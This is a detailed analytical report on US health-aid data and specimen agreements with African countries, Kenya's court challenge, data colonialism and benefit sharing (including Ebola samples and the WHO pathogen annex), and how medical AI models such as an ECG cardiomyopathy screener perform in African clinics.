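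Those assurances match the main provisions of Kenya's agreement, under which Kenyan law prevails if the two countries' laws conflict and the United States must report any breach. Human Rights Watch criticises the framework for applying Kenyan law only to information shared for audits, but the Data Sharing Agreement closes that gap by requiring Kenya to supply data in line with its own privacy laws. The assurances are less convincing for countries such as Liberia and Mozambique, which have no comprehensive data protection law.

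The need to verify results is a good reason for some access. The new strategy sends money to governments instead of the charities and contractors that used to report back to Washington, and Congress can reasonably ask whether the drugs it paid for reached patients. Kenya and the United States planned to use surveys as well as audits, with up to $10 million of American money for a survey in each of 2027 and 2029. Surveys and spot checks can show whether a programme works, and they don't require a standing login to national systems. Verification also doesn't explain why the United States would need 25 years of data for five years of aid, and Kenya's seven-year term suggests that it didn't need data for that long.

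Outbreaks are another reason, because a virus that spreads unnoticed in one country can soon reach others. Kenya aimed to detect a suspected outbreak within seven days, tell the United States within one more day and complete its first response within another seven. American officials also want to get pathogen data through the agreements because their country has left the World Health Organization and so lost access to the network countries use to share it.

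Separate deals also fill that gap unevenly. Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security under President Biden, told ProPublica that the United States needed data and samples from all nine neighbours of the Democratic Republic of Congo to work on the Ebola outbreak there. Five had no agreement at the time. By October 2026, three of them had signed, but the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo had not.

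### The case in Kenya's courts

Okiya Omtatah, a Kenyan senator, and the Consumers Federation of Kenya went to court within days of the signing. They argued that the government had made the agreement without consulting the public or asking Parliament to approve it, and that the deal put patients' privacy at risk. On 11 December 2025 the High Court suspended the data-sharing provisions. On 19 December it suspended the whole agreement until it could hear the case.

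The government asked the Court of Appeal to lift the suspension. The judges did so on 12 May 2026 and published their reasons in October, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), so reports differ on when the suspension ended. The agreement could therefore go ahead from May while the High Court considered whether it was lawful.

The three appeal judges gave most weight to patients who depended on the money. The government had told them that the suspension threatened programmes serving about 1.4 million Kenyans, and that interrupted HIV and tuberculosis treatment could breed drug resistance. A court can restore a right to be consulted later, but the judges wrote of the patients, "Some even risk losing their lives which is an irreversible consequence."

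Omtatah and Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, replied that a need for health care should not suspend constitutional safeguards. Opponents of the agreement also argued that the government had already raised its own spending to cover gaps in aid. The judges did not decide whether the agreement was constitutional, but stressed that no court had yet found against it.

On 8 December 2026, Justice Patricia Nyaundi of Kenya's High Court declared both the framework and the Data Sharing Agreement void with immediate effect. KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) reports that she based the ruling on Article 10 of the constitution, which requires public participation, transparency and accountability. She held that the executive could not commit Kenyans to such an agreement without meaningful public participation. She described the framework as "not a treaty but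 a binding bilateral agreement", although the two governments had written that it bound neither of them. On that reasoning, a government can't avoid public scrutiny by calling an agreement non-binding.

News reports disagree about whether she also ruled on the data terms. New Vision's *Court declares US-Kenya health deal unconstitutional* (2026) mentions only the lack of public participation. allAfrica's *Kenyan Court Voids $2.45 Billion U.S. Health Deal* (2026) cites the Associated Press as reporting that she also found the medical data provisions unconstitutional. *Court declares Kenya US health funding deal unconstitutional* (2026), in Ghana's New Statesman, reports a failure to meet constitutional privacy requirements.

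The accounts can all be true if she ruled on both public participation and the data terms, but the public participation ground is better supported. If the government broke only the consultation rules, it could hold hearings and sign the same text again, but if the data terms are themselves unconstitutional, it would have to renegotiate them with Washington.

The judge also rejected a request by the Attorney General and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner to delay the ruling for 30 days. The commissioner's office is the regulator whose approval was meant to protect patients under the deal, and Oluga had said that the commissioner cleared the agreement before it was signed. The office had already sided with the government on the main American request, though this does not show that it would have approved every other one.

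Aden Duale, the health minister, said that the government would appeal and obey the orders in the meantime. allAfrica (2026) reports that he told patients to keep taking their medication and promised that treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria would continue without interruption. This is hard to reconcile with the warnings his government had given the appeal judges, though both could be accurate for different periods. The framework had planned an extra stock of HIV drugs for 2026, which could carry clinics through a short gap if it arrived, but not through years without American money.

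The appeal judges may now have to weigh the same danger to patients against an actual finding that the deal is unconstitutional. But the deal could also harm patients. Maleche and colleagues warn that people who fear their health information will be exposed may stay away from HIV testing, so a data deal that frightens them could undermine the treatment it pays for.

### Signing, bargaining and refusing

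Other governments received the same template but ended up with quite different terms. The table covers the cases where at least some details are public.

| Country | Outcome | Health data | Specimens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Signed December 2025; court voided it a year later, appeal announced | Aggregate data for seven years | No specimen agreement, but shares pathogen data |
| Uganda | Signed December 2025 | Direct access to nine systems for seven years | Agreement signed |
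| Rwanda | Signed December 2025 | 25 years | Agreement signed |
| Nigeria | Signed December 2025 | Terms still to be negotiated when it signed | Sharing starts within five days of a request |
| Tanzania | Signed July 2026 | Not public | Minister says there is no agreement |
| Zambia | Signed October 2026 after stalled talks | No separate agreement public | No separate agreement public |
| Zimbabwe and Ghana | Withdrew from talks | None | None |

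Uganda's data agreement shows more clearly than Kenya's what access could mean in practice. American officials and their contractors get direct, real-time access to nine systems, including the central repository for all the country's health information and the system that manages electronic medical records. The data they receive should be aggregate and free of identifying details. The agreement permits sharing sensitive personal data only under strict conditions, including patients' consent and an international health emergency. But these limits are harder to enforce when the recipients can log in to a system that holds individual records than when they receive a monthly table of totals. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, doubts that his government could control the data once it had left the country.

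Uganda could hardly refuse the United States' offer of up to $1.7 billion over five years, even though it was less than before. Vincent Lin of Partners in Health, a medical charity, calculated that by 2030 Uganda would receive 45% less American health funding than when President Trump returned to office.

Nigeria expects about $2.1 billion in aid by one account and $1.8 billion by another, and plans to spend about $3 billion more of its own money on health. It agreed to give much more than Kenya did on specimens, and must start sending requested material within five days unless it and the United States agree on another timetable. But it won some concessions. A committee must approve specimens case by case, and the United States must credit Nigerian institutions in publications. Of the six specimen agreements ProPublica reviewed, only Nigeria's includes a commitment to "priority access" to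 any resulting medicines.

Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* compares seven specimen agreements and finds that all of them kept most of the template. Nigeria, Uganda and Mozambique obtained a promise that the United States would tell them when it passed their samples to an outside organisation. But their agreements also dropped the limit of ten recipients, which leaves them less able to control how widely their samples are shared. In March 2026, the lawyer Bernard Okpi sued the Nigerian government over its agreement, alleging among other things that it violates the right to privacy.

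Zimbabwe objected mainly to getting nothing in return. Nick Mangwana, a senior official in its information ministry, said the country would have supplied data and biological resources for years with no guarantee of the vaccines or treatments they helped to create. He also said the United States had not offered its own disease data in exchange. This objection is strong against the demand for specimens but weaker against audits of American-funded programmes, because Zimbabwe would already have received the drugs the auditors were checking.

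Ghana withdrew too. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, attribute its decision to concerns over data and biological specimens. ProPublica and African Business report that Ghana rejected the offer or halted talks over data. As of October 2026, neither country was on Public Citizen's list, and nor were Namibia and South Africa.

In Zambia, the bargaining extended beyond health. Zambian negotiators questioned why the country should share data for 25 years in return for five years of aid. A leaked draft also made the whole health agreement conditional on a separate pact that, according to the New York Times, would require mining reforms. A draft memo for Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted by Human Rights Watch, argued that negotiators "needed to threaten or actually withdraw assistance" to make progress. There is no public evidence that the United States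 tied health agreements to minerals in other countries.

Zambia signed its agreement on 8 October 2026. Public Citizen lists a main text but no separate data or specimen agreement. Washington may have dropped its demands for data and specimens, but the list is also blank for countries such as Liberia, where neither the United States nor the partner government has released the data terms.

ProPublica reports that by mid-2026 the loss of aid was already proving devastating in Zambia, Zimbabwe and Ghana, whose governments had held out. Alberto Lemma of ODI Global, a London think tank, told African Business that countries lose nothing by keeping their data and should bargain together for better terms, such as access to the AI tools that companies build with it. That is true of the data itself, but countries that refuse to share it can lose the HIV drugs tied to it. Bargaining together might have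 made refusal less damaging, because Washington could not easily have cut off 25 countries at once, but the governments negotiated one at a time and mostly in secret.

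## Data colonialism and the sharing of benefits

Zimbabwe's complaint that it would supply data and samples and get nothing back fits a larger pattern that some writers on African health call data colonialism. They argue that powerful organisations take data from less powerful societies on unequal terms and capture its value elsewhere. They usually propose benefit sharing as a remedy, in which the suppliers of data or samples receive part of what others gain from using them.

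### Where the term comes from

Media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias introduced the term "data colonialism". *Data-Driven HIV Humanitarianism, Data Colonialism, and Data Ethics* (Mwinsa, Ferguson and Griffiths, 2026) quotes their definition of it as "a social order in which the continuous extraction of data from our lives" produces great wealth and inequality worldwide. Couldry and Mejias compare technology companies' collection of data to the seizure of land in colonial Zimbabwe. Their thesis covers anyone whose phone or apps collect data, whether in London or Harare.

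Writers who apply the idea of data colonialism to Africa also draw on an older idea. Eke, Chavarriaga and Stahl (2025), in *Decoloniality impact assessment for AI*, describe "coloniality", the survival of colonial patterns of power after colonial rule ends, and note that Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, called this neo-colonialism. A writer who uses "colonial" in this sense doesn't have to show that anyone invaded a country or forced a patient to give blood.

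Sharifah Sekalala, a specialist in global health law at the University of Warwick, has done much to apply the idea to African health. In a 2024 article, she and Chatikobo argued that companies, lenders and foundations were pressing poorer countries to adopt policies that turn digital health into a financial asset. In *America First, Africa Last* (2026), Sekalala, Lake and colleagues apply the term "digital colonialism" to the American health agreements, under which, they write, "African lives are counted and monitored to manage risk elsewhere". They worry that in future insurers might use such data to refuse customers, or security agencies might use it to single out border populations.

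Kakraba, Agyemang and Srivastav (2026), in *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health*, take a stronger position. They consider a system colonial if a Kenyan hospital relies on a diagnostic model that an American company trained on Kenyan data and patented, even if the model's predictions are unbiased. On that view, evidence that the model helps Kenyan patients does not rebut the charge, which concerns only who owns and controls the model.

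### The argument and the evidence it needs

The thesis is easier to test as an argument with four premises.

1. African health data has value to others.
2. External organisations gather it on unequal terms.
3. People outside Africa capture most of the value.
4. The people and countries that supply the data end up worse off, or receive less than they fairly should.

To support the first premise, we need evidence of an actual use of the data that somebody paid for or built a career on, such as a drug, a grant or a publication, and not just a comparison of data to oil. For the second, we need to know what the suppliers agreed to, who wrote the terms, and whether the suppliers could have refused without losing something they needed. For the third, we need to count both what was taken and what came back, including any medicines, money and training.

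The fourth depends on what we compare the outcome with. A woman who receives HIV drugs from a programme that collects her data is better off than she would be with no programme, but she may still receive less than her government could have won for her from a stronger bargaining position. Similarly, a worker on a very low wage may be better off than an unemployed one and still be underpaid.

Sharing data can also leave its suppliers worse off than before, whether or not anyone makes money from it. In 2021, South Africa shared the genome of the newly discovered Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus through GISAID, an international database of virus sequences. Mwinsa and colleagues note that some European countries used the information to impose travel bans on African countries.

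### Ebola blood and one woman's virus

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,300 people. Foreign laboratories helped test patients, and many kept the leftover blood. According to *Challenges to biobanking in LMICs during COVID-19*, more than 50,000 samples left the region for unidentified laboratories, mainly in rich countries, without the states' authorisation or proper consent. Scientists in Sierra Leone, Guinea and Liberia could not access them for their own research. When the WHO tried to make an inventory of the remaining samples, some countries, most of them rich, refused to cooperate.

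African Arguments' *Insiders Insight* summarises an investigation by the journalist Emmanuel Freudenthal, who found that the three governments had also known little about the exports. Some of the governments wrote to the laboratories to reassert ownership, but not all the laboratories responded. Many of the patients Freudenthal interviewed said they would have agreed to the research if anyone had asked.

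At least one large collection of samples left Sierra Leone with its government's approval, according to the British government's *Secure specimen transfer from Ebola Biobank to the UK* (2019). Public Health England, then Britain's public health agency, ran three laboratories in Sierra Leone and moved most of their leftover samples to the UK in 2015. *The Ministry of Health and Sanitation, Sierra Leone* (2019), by Hannigan, Whitworth and colleagues, some of whom worked for the agency or the health ministry, reports that the biobank holds about 9,955 samples, 1,108 of which tested positive for Ebola, and that the ministry still owns them.

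A governance group decides who may use the samples. Three of its members are Sierra Leoneans, and the others come from the WHO, Wellcome, the British government and a London university, so the Sierra Leoneans appear to be in a minority. However, Sierra Leone's national ethics committee must also approve every project, which gives the country a veto. Each researcher signs a contract that guarantees the rights of Sierra Leone's government to any intellectual property. The patients never consented to research, because the laboratories were collecting blood for diagnosis in an emergency. Foday Sahr, a Sierra Leonean professor, jointly led one of the first four projects, which studied what had made children ill who tested negative for Ebola.

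These terms are much better than those for the missing 50,000 samples, but they would not have covered the most valuable product of the epidemic's data. In March 2014, two brothers and their 28-year-old sister caught Ebola in Kissidougou, Guinea. Only the sister survived. Her sample went to Europe, where the Bernhard Nocht Institute in Hamburg sequenced her virus, now known as C15. In July, the institute posted the sequence, with no conditions on its use, in GenBank, a public database that the US government sponsors. The first scientific report on these patients stated that "informed consent was not obtained" because the work was part of the emergency response.

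Hammond (2019), in *Ebola*, a briefing for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that Regeneron, an American drug company, downloaded the sequence and made parts of the virus's genetic code from scratch. The company used them to develop a treatment from antibodies, proteins that bind to the virus, and applied for a patent in January 2015. By May 2019 the US government had paid Regeneron more than $190 million and had contracted to pay another $215.8 million for the national emergency stockpile. Regeneron held patents in the United States, Nigeria and South Africa, and had applied for them in over 100 other countries. Hammond found no public sign of any agreement with Guinea.

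The Hamburg institute had a benefit-sharing rule, but only for physical samples. When it sent a vial of Guinean virus to the University of Texas in 2015, the contract required anyone who used it commercially to stop and negotiate terms with Guinea. Regeneron did not need a vial, so the contract did not apply to it. Hammond argues that the institute could have attached the same terms to the sequence, but does not blame it for sequencing the virus quickly, which helped the response.

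The drug has helped some African patients. In a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about a third of the patients who received it died, compared with around half of those given an older treatment. But Shashikant (2023), in *Ebola Inequity Reinforces Need for Comprehensive Access & Benefit Sharing Mechanism*, cites a report by the medical charity MSF that access in the affected countries was at a "standstill" more than two years after the drug's approval, during which there had been five more outbreaks. According to Ahamed, in *Regeneron Antibody Maftivimab Recommended By WHO For Ebola Trials*, Regeneron has since said that WHO advisers recommended testing one of the drug's antibodies against the Bundibugyo type of Ebola in Congo and Uganda. If it works, patients there could benefit again, but through the company's cooperation rather than any right held by Guinea.

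Sierra Leone has since tightened its rules. *Regulating clinical trials in a resource-limited setting* describes a permit system that requires anyone exporting samples to show evidence of consent and a transfer agreement, and to report on the results every year. This would make it harder to repeat the unauthorised exports, which involved both local and foreign institutions. It would do less about a case like Guinea's, because a scientist can put a sequence online without physically exporting anything.

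### The genotyping chip

A genotyping chip tests a person's DNA at hundreds of thousands of positions where people are known to differ, which costs much less than reading the whole genome. A chip based mainly on European DNA misses many variants that are common in Africa, so designers need African genomes to choose the right positions.

Adebamowo, Callier and colleagues (2023), in *The promise of data science for health research in Africa*, mention the "unauthorized use of DNA samples from African populations" to develop such a chip among recent controversies in research ethics. They do not name the laboratory, describe what the donors had agreed to or report how the dispute ended. Their account supports the premise about unequal terms but does not show who profited or whether anyone made amends.

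A remedy is difficult because the designers need the DNA only while they are choosing which positions in the genome the chip will read. A laboratory that returned every sample afterwards could still make and sell the chip. Stopping sales would not obviously help the donors, because African researchers need chips that work well on African DNA. A fairer settlement might give African laboratories the chips at a low price and a say in the design, but that is easiest to negotiate before anyone sends the samples.

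Donors may care less about whether a product is sold than about whether they are asked. *Ethical considerations for biobanking and use of genomics data in Africa*, a review of published studies, describes one study in which lay people were willing to share samples with companies. Some wanted new researchers to contact them first because they feared that findings might be used to discriminate against Nigerians. This resembles what the Ebola patients told Freudenthal, but it is only one study, and participants in another did not want their samples to go to the UK, the United States, Europe or Israel.

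### HIV programme data

HIV programmes collect far more data than was collected in either of these cases, and they give much more back. According to Mwinsa and colleagues, PEPFAR and the Global Fund helped pay for the treatment of over 25 million people in 2024. Drawing on a history by Crane, they describe how a young Ugandan doctor named Atuhaire recorded every patient on HIV drugs in a ledger, which became an electronic database with donor money and technical support from PEPFAR. Foreign collaborators used the data for research, and the data also helped win further grants for projects in Uganda.

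Mwinsa and colleagues doubt that patients in such programmes freely agree to what happens to their data. They give the example of Lesotho, which has 228 HIV treatment sites for about two million people and where patients often have to choose between donor-funded treatment and none. They conclude that few, if any, patients in the region give valid consent to data collection by these organisations.

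Having no alternative does not by itself make a patient's consent to data sharing invalid. If it did, the same patient couldn't validly agree to take the clinic's drugs, and few people would say the clinic should therefore withhold them. It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that her treatment should not depend on her agreeing to let the clinic send her test results to a university abroad. The clinic has to record those results to treat her, but it does not have to send them abroad.

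Governments agreed to much of this collection. Mwinsa and colleagues write that officials are often lenient with aid organisations because they see them as partners and need data they could not afford to collect themselves. Funders need the data too. The Global Fund spent $26.6 billion on HIV between 2002 and June 2024 and has to show its donors what the money achieved.

The evidence for the third premise is weaker here. Mwinsa and colleagues show that researchers gained publications and organisations gained grants, but they do not identify a company that made money from HIV programme data. The treatment patients received was probably worth far more than the data that left. The evidence of unequal power is stronger, because PEPFAR could take its databases offline without the agreement of the countries that supplied the data.

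Patients also bear most of the risk if their records leak. In surveys from 15 African countries, about 47% of people expressed discriminatory attitudes towards people with HIV. In another survey, 43% of respondents in Cameroon and 38% in Uganda had experienced stigma in HIV clinics within a year. A clinic's own register can also leak, so external organisations add to the risk mainly by making more copies of the records and giving more people access to them.

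Mwinsa and colleagues want agreements that oblige organisations to return tools, dashboards and updated models to the health systems that supplied the data. They also want independent oversight and a real chance for patients to opt out, but they do not want programmes to collect less data.

### Objections and replies

A drug company can object that data is worth little until someone does costly work on it. Anyone could download the C15 sequence from July 2014. In *Making A Drug You Hope No One Will Ever Need*, Stahl, a Regeneron executive, credits the company's antibody technology and support from the US government. The virus was spreading in three countries, so a company could probably have found a similar sequence elsewhere.

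This is a good reason not to pay Guinea most of the drug's revenue for one sequence, but a weaker reason to leave African countries with no claim at all. The drug also needed a trial, and Congolese patients took part in it during a dangerous outbreak. The US government received doses in return for its money. Guinea contributed a virus and Congo a trial site, but there is no public sign that either had a contract entitling it to doses.

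A second objection is that free reuse saves lives and takes nothing away. Guinea still has the sequence after others copy it, whereas a farmer who loses land can no longer farm it. Extra paperwork can also lead to deaths in an epidemic. *Promoting Scientific Transparency to Facilitate the Safe and Open International Exchange* reports that ethics boards were overwhelmed during the Ebola response and that poor capacity to transfer data and materials held research back.

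However, Regeneron got the sequence without conditions and then obtained patents that could stop a manufacturer in Nigeria or South Africa from making the drug. American taxpayers paid for much of the drug's development, which weakens any argument by the company that nobody would invest in medicines without patents. Countries that supply sequences could also become less open if they get nothing back, because a government that expects a travel ban and no vaccine has a reason to delay reporting its next outbreak. One compromise would let scientists study a sequence freely and require payment or doses only from those who sell a product based on it.

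The colonial comparison can also hide what Africans decided. European powers divided most of the continent among themselves in about ten years after 1880, largely by force. But Sierra Leone's health ministry approved the British biobank of Ebola samples, a Ugandan doctor began the HIV database, and South Africa chose to publish the Omicron genome. Calling every bad deal colonial may let African officials who failed to enforce their own laws escape blame.

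Supporters of the thesis can reply that neo-colonialism always involved local governments, and that a government can sign willingly even when it has little choice. That fairly describes a ministry that depends on a donor for HIV drugs, but it fits South Africa's decision on Omicron much less well. Supporters also don't always treat Africans as passive. Eke and colleagues, for example, praise Masakhane, a network in which African researchers and speakers build their own language datasets and translation models. The comparison with colonialism is most useful for explaining why African countries often bargain from a weak position. It can't establish that a particular deal was unfair, which depends on who agreed to what and who gained.

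### How benefit sharing works

Most benefit-sharing rules come from treaties on plants, animals and microbes. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity and its Nagoya Protocol, a company that wants a country's genetic resources should get the country's informed consent and agree terms with it beforehand. Hammond complains that a company can avoid these duties by using a genetic sequence instead of a physical sample. The treaties do not cover human DNA or patient records, so any sharing of benefits from those depends on other laws or individual contracts.

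| Benefit | How it works | Why it is hard to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Authorship, citation, or time to publish first | People who download a public file may not know or state where it came from |
| Training | Grants for degrees, courses and laboratory skills | Trained staff may leave when the grant ends |
| Access to products | Free or cheap doses, or a place in the queue | In an epidemic, governments that paid for the doses want them first |
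| Technology transfer | A licence, plus the know-how and equipment to make the product | A licence is of little use without the know-how and a factory with steady orders |
| Royalties | A share of the income from sales | The supplier must prove that the product used its data |

Credit is the easiest benefit to provide, yet the review of African biobanking found complaints that foreign researchers published work on exported samples without crediting local scientists. H3Africa's policies gave African researchers a protected period to publish before others could use their data. This works when one funder can enforce the rule on everyone it pays, but the rule does not bind outsiders who later find the data.

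In 2022 the US National Institutes of Health awarded 20 grants worth $74.5 million for health data science in Africa, seven of them for training programmes. But skills are of limited use without equipment. The Ebola biobank's samples can go only to researchers with access to a laboratory of the highest biosafety level, unless someone first makes the samples safe. Even with full rights to the samples, Sierra Leonean scientists might have to send them to someone else's laboratory.

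Royalties raise the hardest questions about fairness. Kakraba and colleagues ask whether data that improves a model's performance by 20% should earn its suppliers 20% of the revenue. Even calculating such a share is difficult. Suppose a company trains a tuberculosis model on a million chest X-rays, 100,000 of them from one country. Removing those images might hardly change the results if the other countries' images are similar, but it could make the model useless in mining towns if the 100,000 are the only images of miners' lungs. In that case, the country's share would depend on which hospitals buy the model. Most research never earns anything, so a poor country might do better to ask for free use of the finished tool.

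Benefit sharing usually relies on the supplier's power to refuse access. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that this power is weak for pathogens because a company can often get the same virus from another country, and tracing which sequence went into which product may be impractical. Love, who works for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, adds that tying benefit sharing to access hinders scientific cooperation, and proposes that governments instead require it when they authorise or buy a pandemic product.

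This would have covered Regeneron without any argument about downloads. But a company that expects few sales in Guinea could decline to sell there, so the approach depends on the governments with the largest markets. Those governments would have to use their power over manufacturers to benefit patients in other countries while their own voters want the same doses.

### The WHO's pathogen annex

The WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) for later. The annex is meant to ensure that countries quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and quickly receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. It does not cover patient records or human DNA, so it would not settle disputes like those over HIV data and the genotyping chip.

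The negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's annual meeting of member states, gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two models they discussed in July. African governments proposed a federated model. A country that found a new virus would keep control of the samples and raw data, and companies would get access through a network of national and regional institutions coordinated by the WHO. The European Union proposed a hybrid model, which would keep existing laboratories and databases and connect them through common rules, with several kinds of access.

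Both models would give each sample a permanent identifier that stays linked to any sequence made from it, so a sequence like C15 could be traced back to Guinea. The identifier alone would not oblige anyone to pay. That obligation would come from a contract, and the main dispute is over when the obligation should apply and how much of it to settle in advance.

More than 80 countries, many of them African, submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025 that would place enforceable duties on users as soon as they get access to pathogens. The EU and other industrialised countries warn that strict terms at the earliest stage of research would slow work, burden small companies and drive scientists to get pathogens outside the system. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU's chief negotiator called the proposals a "transactional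 approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied, "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to."

Cullinan writes that the EU opposes standard contracts, while Buder writes that both models include binding ones. The difference seems to be whether the annex itself would contain complete contracts or only minimum requirements for the WHO to use in negotiating with each manufacturer. Minimum requirements would be more flexible, but suppliers would share their viruses without knowing exactly what they would get in return.

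The September talks did not reach a consensus either. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and sequence databases should take part, although their positions were getting closer. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target for submitting a finished text to the Assembly.

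Even a strong annex would have a gap, because the United States has left the WHO and sponsors the database from which Regeneron took the C15 sequence. If laboratories keep posting sequences there without conditions, companies will have little reason to sign a contract for the same information. Sekalala and colleagues regard the American health agreements as the beginnings of a rival system in which each country negotiates alone. A country that has promised its specimens to Washington can still join the WHO's system, but a company that can get the same virus through the American system may not need the WHO's permission.

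## What external collection means for medical AI

Regeneron could start work on its Ebola drug with a single viral sequence, but a medical AI model usually needs records or images from thousands of patients, so it matters more who appears in the data and who holds it. Critics of external collection often conflate two complaints. One is that AI works badly for African patients because too few of them are in the training data. The other is that whoever holds the data decides which AI gets built and who profits from it.

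The complaints about representation and control need different evidence, and fixing one problem can make the other worse. A ministry could improve African representation by giving every AI company a copy of its X-rays, but it would lose most of its control over them. If it kept every image at home, it could end up with a collection too small to train a useful model.

### Health data poverty

A population is in health data poverty when it cannot benefit from a technology because too little data represents it. *An introduction to digital determinants of health* also applies the term to individuals and small groups. People who rarely use health services leave few records, so a rural district can be data-poor in a country whose city hospitals have plenty of data.

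A much-cited count of the geographic imbalance in clinical AI data comes from *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022). The team used software to identify 7,314 clinical AI papers published in 2019. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (Rana, Bhagat and colleagues, 2026) cites the review for the finding that ten high-income countries supplied 71% of the datasets, and the United States alone 41%. Those percentages come from a much smaller sample, because Celi and colleagues read 600 of the papers and could identify the country in 505. The United States supplied 206 of those datasets, China 69, and Africa two, one from Zambia and one from South Africa.

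The review is now dated. It covered only English-language papers from a single year, and it gave a study of 100 patients the same weight as one of 100,000. Still, no plausible correction for these limits would make two datasets out of 505 a fair share for a continent with more than a sixth of the world's people.

Newer counts cover narrower fields. Rana and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 110 public collections of MRI scans, none of which came from a low- or middle-income country. They also report that 3.6% of the files behind AI devices listed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disclosed patients' race or ethnicity. Because that figure measures reporting, a company that left out race may still have tested its device on a mixed group, but a hospital in Accra has no way to find out.

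There is much less evidence on how badly the models then perform. Many writers warn that AI will be inaccurate for African patients, but few have measured its accuracy. *Between the hype and harm* (Tapera and Mgutshini, 2026) searched for work on health AI and marginalised people in sub-Saharan Africa and found 23 sources that met its criteria. Only four were empirical studies, and the rest were reviews, commentaries, ethics papers and policy reports. The evidence came mostly from a few countries, above all South Africa and Nigeria.

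### Why a model can fail on people it has not seen

A medical AI model learns patterns from particular patients, machines and clinics. It can fail when any of these change, so a difference in patients' ancestry is only one possible cause of failure.

In South Africa, for example, the median age at breast cancer diagnosis is between 40 and 50 for Black women and between 60 and 65 for white women, according to *Advances in Breast Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment in Africa* (Piso, Teer and colleagues, 2026). Younger women tend to have denser breast tissue, which looks white on an X-ray, as tumours do. A model trained mainly on older women's scans has learned from few examples of tumours hidden in this way.

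Local data can also make a model inaccurate. In a Nigerian study of surgically removed tumours, about 80% appeared to lack oestrogen receptors, which a tumour needs for hormone drugs to work. In a study in the same region that used small needle samples, which laboratories can preserve faster, about 27% lacked them. Piso and colleagues attribute the gap to delays in preserving the larger specimens, which destroy the signs that the test detects. A model trained on the surgical samples would be wrong about Nigerian patients even though its data came from them.

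A medical model trained on data from one African country, such as Kenya, may perform poorly in another, such as Senegal. Yakubu, Anazodo and colleagues (2025), in *Themed Challenges to Solve Data Scarcity in Africa*, point out that the continent has more than 3,000 ethnic groups and the greatest genetic diversity in the world. Differences between hospitals can matter too. Celi and colleagues describe an American study of more than 150,000 chest X-rays in which a model was accurate at the centre that built it but performed poorly at another hospital in the same country.

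### An American heart model in Nigerian hospitals

The most thorough test of medical AI in African clinics concerns peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart late in pregnancy or in the months after birth. Northern Nigeria has the highest reported rate in the world, about one case in 96 live births, and roughly half of the women diagnosed die. Doctors confirm the condition with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart, but many Nigerian hospitals have no cardiologist. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical signals, is simpler to take, and AI can search it for signs of a weakened heart.

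Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had trained an ECG model on about 94,000 of the clinic's patients, whose average age was 61.5. *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of whether AI could help much younger women. The trial randomly assigned pregnant women and new mothers at six Nigerian teaching hospitals to usual care or to AI-guided screening, which used a standard ECG and a portable digital stethoscope that also records a heart trace.

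*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that the trial enrolled 1,232 women, and that doctors found a weak heart in 4.1% of the screened group and 2.0% of the other group. *Contextual challenges in implementing artificial intelligence for healthcare in low-resource environments* (Adedinsewo, Onietan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at one extra case for every 47 women screened. The stethoscope's model was also accurate. Given one woman with a weak heart and one without, it gave the higher risk score to the woman with the weak heart about 97% of the time, according to figures in *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*.

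Part of the gain probably came from checking everyone. Under usual care, a woman is unlikely to get an echocardiogram unless somebody suspects a problem, so a simpler check on every patient might also have found more cases. The hospitals were also unusual in having 27 cardiologists between them, and a diagnosis helps a woman only if somebody can treat her.

*Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* (Adedinsewo, Johnson and colleagues, September 2026) compared two versions of the ECG model on 1,820 women in four countries. The newer version was trained on data from 676,579 Mayo Clinic patients. The 576 Nigerian women came from the earlier trial, so this new test of the model included no new Nigerian participants. The table shows how many of the women with a weak heart each version flagged.

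| Place | Maker of the ECG machine | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | GE | 13 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| Florida, US | GE | 23 of 48 | 32 of 48 |
| Georgia, US | Philips | 12 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| North Dakota, US | GE | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Israel | GE | 6 of 19 | 9 of 19 |
| Pakistan | Bionet | 4 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

The newer version caught all 17 Nigerian cases in the analysis but only 52 of 74 in the United States, where all its training data came from. Race does not obviously explain the difference, since most of the women in Florida and Georgia were Black too. With only 17 cases, the true rate in Nigeria could be as low as about 81%. The table leaves out three Nigerian women with weak hearts because their recordings failed the software's quality check. If they count as misses, the model found 17 of 20.

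In Pakistan, the model missed most of the sick women because their scores fell below its fixed cut-off for flagging a case. It still ranked the women there fairly well, giving the sicker of two women the higher score about 89% of the time. The researchers suggest several causes. The Pakistani hospital was the only one to use Bionet machines, which were rare in the model's training data, its exported traces did not match the printed ones, and its doctors estimated heart function by eye. All the women there were also South Asian, so the study cannot separate the effect of the machine from any effect of the population. A lower cut-off might recover many of the missed cases, but setting it would require local data.

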